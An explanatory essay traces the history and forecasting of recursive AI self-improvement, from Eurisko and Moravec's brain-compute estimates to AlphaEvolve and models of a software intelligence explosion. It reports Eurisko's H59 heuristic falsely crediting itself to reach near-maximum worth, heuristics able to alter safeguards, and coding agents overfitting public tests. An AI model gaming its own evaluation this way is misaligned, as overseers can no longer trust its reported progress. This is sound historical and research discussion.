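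Eurisko grew out of Lenat's doctoral project AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for a more general version of any concept with few examples. By altering and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes. But Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after the first 200 discoveries. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to the arithmetic AM had built from sets. The program needed new heuristics, and he wanted it to write them itself.

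### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Eurisko stores each concept as a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, for example, has slots for the kind of weapon it is, how it causes damage, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for when it applies and what it does, so a heuristic that can edit concepts can also edit other heuristics.

Lenat's first attempts at this gave terrible results. Each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, and some of these held more than a page of Lisp code. A small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Over six years he split the two slots into dozens of narrower ones, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced heuristics that made sense.

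One of his examples concerns a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had been useful many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record.
2. A further heuristic noticed that H12's condition joined several tests with AND, and made a copy of H12 that used OR.
3. The copy claimed to be potentially relevant far more often, but it was never truly relevant more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it.
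4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's condition. The program tried them out cautiously and kept that rule and a variant of another.

This is a case of a program learning how to change itself, though it learned only to avoid one kind of bad edit. The program could also alter the loop that chose its tasks, because Lenat had stored that loop as units too. He reports that changes to the loop always led to bugs.

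### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. A ship has about 50 parameters, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and looked for rules that would have picked the winner. It used those rules to guide its next changes. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing. Together, these figures give an average of about eight minutes per battle, within the 2 to 30 minutes they both mention.

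The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the human player destroyed about 50 of Eurisko's ships but lost all but one of their own. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

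The second win is the better evidence of learning, because one general heuristic still helped after many of the old designs had become illegal or useless. The heuristic was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

Eurisko found loopholes in the game's rules, and Lenat did not claim that it understood naval warfare. For example, a hit on the crew cuts its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people become 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

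Lenat also did much of the work himself. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

### The rule that took credit

Eurisko rated its heuristics partly by what they had helped to discover. One of the first it wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. By watching it closely, Lenat found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture.

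Fixing this was hard, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat put there. He finally added a small protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another heuristic was that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

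H59 shows why a self-improving program needs a measure of improvement that it can't edit. Otherwise, it may well raise its score without doing better work, since that is often easier. Lenat solved the problem with the protected layer, a part of the program that Eurisko couldn't modify.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Results outside the game were mixed. In 500 hours of mathematics, Eurisko evaluated about a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 heuristics. Lenat was disappointed that none of the heuristics specific to mathematics was powerful. He also gave Eurisko descriptions of about half of its own functions. It found that one Lisp test for equality was faster than another and began swapping them in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the swaps that narrowed a test caused bugs.

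Lenat thought the main difficulty was representing heuristics. AM had done well because short pieces of Lisp code happened to correspond to useful mathematical ideas. They did not correspond to useful heuristics in the same way, so he had to build a suitable representation slot by slot. On average, Eurisko needed a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it had once seemed straightforward to add heuristics as one more field for AM to explore.

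For each new field, someone also had to enter concepts and starting heuristics. According to the Eurisko page on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. Lenat had decided that programs learned slowly because they knew too little.

Nearly all of this rests on Lenat's own account. The tournaments were public, and his paper cites a report of the first one in a Traveller magazine, but Johnson relied mainly on Lenat's papers and interviews. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* describes Eurisko's designs for three-dimensional chips, and two of its three authors came from outside Lenat's research group. Only Lenat vouches for the stories of H12 and H59 and for the 60/40 split. He also decided which discoveries counted as valuable, and he doesn't report whether new heuristics made the next ones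 come faster, as an intelligence explosion would require.

### From faster chips to better code

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It assumed that computing speed doubles every two years because of the work of human researchers. If AI systems equal to those researchers take over, and run on the computers they are improving, two years of work will take them two years the first time. Then they run twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

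2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed becomes infinite after four years. Growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's model, and factories could not keep up, because the tenth doubling would have to take only about a day and a half.

By the essay's calculation, computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain in 2021, so the series would reach its limit in 2025. The hardware did exist by 2021 if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's processing power is right, but no AI systems were as good as human researchers.

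By about 2000 Yudkowsky had moved to a different feedback loop, which already contained most of the idea of a software singularity. It starts with a "seed AI", a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it. The program rewrites part of its source code, which makes it slightly better at rewriting source code, and the improved program tries again. Each round takes as long as writing and testing a change, and none needs a new chip. The program doesn't have to match people at everything to begin with, as long as it is good enough at programming.

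The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, was set up in 2000 to build such a program. Around 2001 it guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably about 2008 or 2010, depending on funding. It never built one, and during the 2000s it turned to the problem of making such a system safe. Yudkowsky has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years.

The 2021 prediction failed because the hardware trend behind it continued without producing the necessary software. The later guess, which also failed, relied on a development plan rather than a trend. Self-improving code avoided the delay in making chips, but a forecast based on it could no longer use the hardware trend, which was the only part of the earlier argument that anyone could extrapolate.

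### What counts as recursive

Many ordinary programs change themselves. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts them into three levels:

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | The code looks different but does the same thing | A computer virus that disguises itself |
| Self-improvement | Performance rises, but the basic algorithm stays | A program that tunes its own settings |
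| Recursive self-improvement | The program gets better at improving itself, and can replace its whole approach more than once | None known in 2015 |

His example of a loop that fades is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. It can't find improvements that its method doesn't look for, and running faster doesn't change the method. The total gain stays below 25%, much as the total is limited in Chalmers's series, where each gain is half the last.

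Eurisko is hard to place in this scheme. It wrote new rules for writing rules, which goes beyond tuning, but it never replaced its basic approach. The top level is also defined strictly, since Yampolskiy says that a truly recursive system is theorised not to suffer from diminishing returns. If ten successive versions of a program each helped build a better one, but by a smaller margin each time, the program would not qualify. Whether returns diminish is the main dispute about the software singularity, so it is better not to settle it by definition.

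He also separates direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect kinds that involve people or other systems. When programmers use improving tools to write better AI, the process is close to indirect self-improvement, but he doesn't count it because the programmers stay the same. In his view, it was still an open problem whether any system could deliberately invent a more capable one.

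### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that AI could eventually transform the world very quickly, but disagreed about whether a single project could do it alone.

Yudkowsky thought a small team might write a program that crossed some threshold of skill at improving itself, and that the program might then outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He argued that the speed of past growth was a poor guide to what would follow, because people had improved their tools, science and institutions but never the brain that did the improving. He described progress in terms of cascades, in which one development leads to another, and cycles, in which the later development helps the original one along. Yampolskiy lists these terms together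 with "insight", new information that greatly increases the ability to find improvements.

Hanson expected growth to spread over many firms. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster than before, and no single group had captured the gains from either, because inventions leak and people trade. He thought the power of a mind came mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills rather than a single clever design, so an AI project would do better to buy most of its parts than to invent them all. He thought the next such change might make the world economy double every few weeks or months, but that rivals would still have time to keep up.

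In their debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson each saw Eurisko as confirming his own view. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because its changes were either blind or produced by simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. He thought a program with real insight into its own design might not stall. Hanson agreed with Lenat that design is overrated and that a program mostly needs to know more.

Language models partly match what both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected. They learned from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest, but they did so through a fairly general method, and nobody had to enter the knowledge by hand as Lenat's team did for Cyc. Several companies now have models of similar ability, which also fits Hanson's picture. This competition doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns what happens after AI can do the research by itself.

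In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to make itself think better. This is close to the question behind Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but Yudkowsky looked for evidence in cases where people can see what larger investments produced. Chess programs gain a fairly steady number of rating points for each doubling of computing power. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, which he took as a sign that larger brains had continued to be an advantage.

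A chess program with more computing power doesn't become better at writing chess programs, and evolution didn't become more intelligent as brains grew, so neither case is very close to a program that redesigns itself. The paper gives no date and no measured return for AI research. But it made the disagreement easier to resolve, because both men could in principle accept the same measurement, which later estimates of r attempt to provide.

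### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a working version of part of this loop in May 2025. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models rewrite programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the loop has five steps:

1. A person provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores the result.
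2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. One of Google's Gemini models proposes an edit.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, because a weaker program may contain an idea that helps later. A fast Gemini model makes most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable model occasionally adds a better one.

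Lenat spent six years dividing heuristics into slots so that a blind change would have a fair chance of making sense. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its changes are not blind. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only thousands of proposals for a problem, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

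Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, says that a scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the kernels, the small programs that do Gemini's heaviest calculations. That kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The second saving can also help AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. A better AlphaEvolve makes Gemini faster to train, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better language models. But the 23% gain cut training time by only 1%, because this kernel accounts for about 5% of training time, which is the most that improving it could save. Even if each round of improvement saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time, and later rounds would probably save less.

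For self-improvement to continue, the developer also has to use the time saved by faster training to train a more capable successor, and that successor has to be noticeably better at finding improvements. Google has published no figure for how much better a successor is at this.

### Later results

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) said the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips and claimed that one of the system's circuit designs had gone directly into the silicon. This chip work belongs to the slower hardware loop. In two days, the system had also found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are company claims, and the update doesn't report how many attempts failed.

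Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore doesn't depend on anything only Google has, which is again closer to Hanson's picture than to that of a lone project.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve, though not AlphaEvolve itself, on 16 problems with five language models and 100 rounds per run. About 30% of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

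Most rounds contributed nothing to the winning program, which was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program. In the programming contests, a typical run found its best program about halfway through. This looks like Yampolskiy's fading loop. However, the runs were short and some of the models were small, so these results can't show what the best models would do with a larger budget.

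Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored the contest programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs' scores rose on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. Unlike H59, these programs couldn't change their own scores, but their scores could still rise without the programs getting better at what people wanted them to do.

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but doesn't change its own control loop. Some newer agents do edit themselves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works on such methods, including SICA, an agent that rewrites its entire Python code. The version that scores best on benchmarks then improves the next one. Other researchers covered by the survey found that the agent with the best score isn't always the one whose descendants improve most, so they select agents by how well their descendants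 do. This finding bears directly on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it means an agent can be better at programming tasks without being better at designing a successor. These agents mostly rewrite the program around a language model and don't change the model itself, which limits how much they can improve.

### What people still supply

With AlphaEvolve, people choose the problem, write the starting program and define what counts as better. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. Defining what counts as better can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals, because they only discovered hidden constraints when the system produced solutions they couldn't use. People also decide which results to adopt, and they train the next Gemini.

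Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that this dependence limits recursive self-improvement as a whole. He points out that models have improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, while research also requires people to choose hypotheses and recognise when an approach has failed. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. The experiment covered only two papers, and more capable models have come out since, so it is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

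The amount of computing needed to check an improvement may matter more. A computer can time a new kernel in seconds, so AlphaEvolve can try thousands of them. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, enough to train a small model. But a developer may have to train a large model with a new training method to find out whether it works for the largest models. The improvements that would do most for a software singularity are therefore among those that take the most computing to test, and a program that proposes them faster would still be limited by how fast computers can test them.

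## The hardware argument and the software-limited singularity of 2010

AlphaEvolve works because a language model already knows how to write code. Before such models existed, many forecasters assumed that the software for intelligent machines would follow once computers were powerful and cheap enough. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out this reasoning, which they attributed to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge:

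1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap within several decades.
2. Once such power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within two decades.
3. There will therefore probably be human-level AI before 2060.

This is the hardware argument. Its conclusion has 34 years left to run.

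### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the best-known estimates for the first premise. Vinge relied on his hardware dates, and Kurzweil borrowed his method. Moravec did not try to simulate neurons. He chose a part of the nervous system whose job robots could already do, and counted how many computer instructions the job took. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) has three steps:

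1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

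The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, a figure he repeated in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Sandberg, who later wrote the 2010 paper with Shulman, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), he pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted the signals between groups of cortical cells and arrived at 10¹⁶ per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low.

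Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue analysed positions as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. It played about as well as Garry Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been a hundred times higher, he could have explained the same result by assuming that Kasparov applied one three-thousandth.

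### Moravec's dates and the machines that arrived

Moravec made several forecasts of when this hardware would exist. He recalled the early ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Forecast made in | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
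| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |

Nobody funded the 1974 project. Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec also wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade. A Foresight Institute post lists a $30 million IBM machine above 10¹⁴ operations per second and a planned one, Roadrunner, expected to reach 10¹⁵, which it did in 2008.

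The forecasts for cheap computers have held up too. By Kurzweil's data, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, which matches Moravec's later estimate for a brain. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and owning that much computing power cost about $25,000 in 2025. A tenth of that, enough to match Moravec's estimate, cost about $2,500. The comparison is rough, because AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel and Moravec was counting the instructions of general-purpose computers. Still, if his estimate is about right, the first premise has come true.

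In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after his date for the hardware. If the two decades in the second premise began around 2023, they end in the 2040s.

### Did intelligence follow the hardware?

Most critics of the hardware argument attack the second premise. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg estimated that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold. Machine intelligence had improved far less. Faster computers had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger jumps.

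Sandberg suggested that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. A researcher may need the result of one experiment before designing the next, and a rare insight may depend on an earlier one. In his example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten years on the same problem, although both groups put in the same number of hours. If he was right, progress would be slow and intermittent however many people and computers were added.

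Moravec had already offered a different explanation in 1998. He argued that AI researchers had not received the faster hardware. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Funding was tight and the number of research groups kept growing, so the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. If Moravec was right, the first half of Sandberg's four decades did not test the second premise.

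The comparison also lacks a common unit. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, and if each doubling brings a similar gain in ability, the total gain can look modest next to the billionfold figure. By Moravec's figures, chess programs went from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 rating points per doubling, including any gains from better programming.

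Robin Hanson, commenting on Moravec's paper, thought the evidence from chess, vision and speech might be unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because the work needed so much processing power. They chose problems they thought were hard because programs lacked knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to solve those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

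Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs a machine capable of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his own estimate. With 1,000 researchers, each workstation reaches that level in year 20. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers, each can have a $10 million machine, which is powerful enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because discoveries depend partly on luck and more people get more chances.

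Hanson pointed out that the model needed an account of how the number of successful trials depends on people and machines. If adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. That plan fails if discoveries have to come in sequence, the bottleneck Sandberg described twelve years later.

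### Why late AI might take off faster

Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this dispute that people who think the software is hard to develop should expect a late and very sudden singularity. This is surprising because difficult software might seem to imply a gradual one.

If the software is easy, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as a computer can run it. That computer will be among the largest anyone can afford, so there will be little spare capacity for more copies, and their number can then grow only as fast as the hardware does. If the software is hard, hardware keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, existing computers will have spare capacity, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies at once or fewer copies at higher speed.

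Suppose the world has 1,000 human AI researchers, each copy of the AI does the work of one of them, and the largest affordable computer doubles in power every two years. In the early case, the AI first works when that computer can run 10 copies, and in the late case, when it can run 100,000.

| Years after the AI first works | Copies, early case | Copies, late case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 |
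| 4 | 40 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 320 | 3.2 million |
| 14 | 1,280 | 12.8 million |

In the early case, the machines add 1% to the research workforce at first and take about 13 years to match the human researchers. The late case begins about 27 years after the early one and is more sudden, because the machines outnumber the people a hundred to one on the first day, raising research labour from 1,000 to 101,000. The number of copies doubles at the same rate in both cases.

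Sandberg considered the late case more dangerous. Governments would have little time to prepare, and whoever made the breakthrough first would have a large advantage and a reason to neglect safety. He mentioned slowing Moore's law as a precaution but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to speed up brain emulation research so that it might arrive before much spare hardware had accumulated.

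The argument's own explanation for the delay weakens it, because if 10,000 people cannot hurry discoveries that come in sequence, 100,000 copies may not hurry them much either. Running the copies faster would help more. Salamon and Bostrom emphasised this use of an overhang in *The Intelligence Explosion*, noting that if the software came late, there might be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed. A thousand copies thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could each do a century of thinking in a year, though their experiments would not necessarily run any faster.

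A late but gradual singularity is also easier to imagine than Sandberg suggested. In Vinge's pessimistic scenario, customers stop buying faster computers that nobody can program, so little hardware overhang builds up. AI might also take over research tasks one at a time, so that the workforce never jumps in size on a single day. An early singularity could be less gradual than the table implies if the first ten copies made their own software more efficient, since the same computer could then run more copies.

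### Training on the largest machines, running millions of copies

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, partly fits the early case, because developers train their best models on the largest computers they can afford. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

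Moravec had not expected spending on this scale. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheaper machines. But in the same paper he predicted that large computers at a factory would train a program once and copy the result into huge numbers of robots, which is a good reason to spend the money. Developers now spread the cost of training over millions of customers in much the same way.

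This separation of training from use also creates an overhang. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same computers could then in principle run the finished model on 300 billion tokens a day, because training takes roughly three times as much calculation per token. If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, as Epoch AI assumes, this equals the output of 1.25 million people. The real number would be lower, because running a model usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

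Epoch AI used a similar calculation in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. At human thinking speed, this would be the work of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

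Another way to estimate how many workers OpenAI's chips could run is to divide their computing power by that of a brain. This gives only about 100,000 workers if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a little over a million by Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. Even the lowest estimate is about ten times the 10,000 or so people Epoch AI counted at all the leading AI companies combined, and the median estimate is 700 times that number.

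These ratios look like the late case, although the models arrived about as early as the hardware allowed. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that in the early case, running an AI would take the largest affordable computer, leaving little room for copies. Deep learning needs that much hardware to train a model but far less to run it, so AI can arrive early and still have a large overhang.

So far the overhang has not produced a sudden takeoff, because the copies could do only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks GPT-5 could perform, and more copies would not have supplied the skills it lacked. If later models acquire those skills one by one, research will speed up gradually. But if one missing skill holds back all the others, a company that develops it could put millions of capable researchers to work as soon as it installed the new model.

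The longer such a skill takes to appear, the larger the overhang becomes. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft data centre could complete about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4's took. If a new idea had made a model of that size good at research in 2025, far more hardware would have been available than when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity had grown at the same rate and its models had not needed more compute to run, 7 million workers would have become about 32 million.

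Some forecasts rely explicitly on this reuse of training hardware. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, given the computer clusters projected for about 2027. He expected each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought such AI might arrive within one to two years, so the forecast period has not yet ended.

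Dean projects that if AI research accelerates sharply, a leading company would be running a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Running them would take 6% of the company's compute, while the experiments they design would take about 35%, nearly six times as much.

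## The 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion

Millions of artificial researchers would probably speed up AI development at first, but progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. If good ideas get harder to find quickly enough, even a workforce that doubles every few months will take longer to make each new advance. In a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson worked out when the workforce would grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating, assuming the number of chips stays fixed.

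### How better software becomes more labour

1. AI systems become able to do every task in AI research. From then on, the stock of computers stays the same.
2. The computers that trained the first such system can run a very large number of copies of it.
3. The copies look for better software.
4. Better software acts as extra research labour. If a system needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. An improvement in ability also counts as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the copies would.
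5. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is usually harder to find than the last.

Eth and Davidson expect the copies to match millions of top human researchers, though perhaps not at first. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Their rough guess is that the extra labour would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

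Progress after that jump depends on steps 4 and 5, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with AIs that write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the two AIs need three months for the first and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

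Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series would be over after eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of two, at which the doubled workforce writes the extra papers in the same time and every doubling takes two months.

### The threshold at r = 1

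Outside the toy model, r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In symbols, software S is proportional to E^r, where E is all the research anyone has done so far. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

1. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Because E grows by this factor every time, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
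3. The workforce is twice as large as during the last doubling, so the time needed is half of what it would otherwise be.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1. The next table shows what it implies if the first doubling takes six months.

| Improvement in software | Months needed, r = 0.8 | Months needed, r = 1 | Months needed, r = 1.2 |
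|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 times | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| 1,024 times | 148 | 60 | 38 |
| About a million times | 983 | 120 | 50 |
| Infinite | never | never | 55 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the whole series takes 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. The twentieth doubling takes about 20 days. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, so a millionfold improvement takes 82 years. In the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p, this model corresponds to p = 2 − 1/r, so the threshold is 1 for both r and p. Solomonoff's equations, with p = 2, are the extreme case in which improvements never get harder to find and r is infinite.

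The infinity in the last column cannot happen. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, one of which must be the best, and signals take time to cross the chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero. In the case that starts at r = 1.2, r would drop below 1 before month 55, and each doubling would start to take longer than the one before. Nobody knows how much software would have improved by then.

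Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below the threshold. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings improve software 32-fold in about ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together. They call this case a fizzle, even though it would start with AI systems that can already do all AI research.

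The formula also assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and have to share the compute for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought's sequel by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that doubling the workforce speeds up research by only about 23%, or a factor of 2^0.3. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

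The threshold is still r = 1, but growth accelerates more gradually. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the series reaches infinity after 176 months, more than three times as long as before. So even if we could measure r perfectly, we would not know how sudden an explosion would be.

### How fast algorithms have improved

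Estimating r first requires knowing how fast software improves. The usual measure is the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields.

| What became more efficient | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
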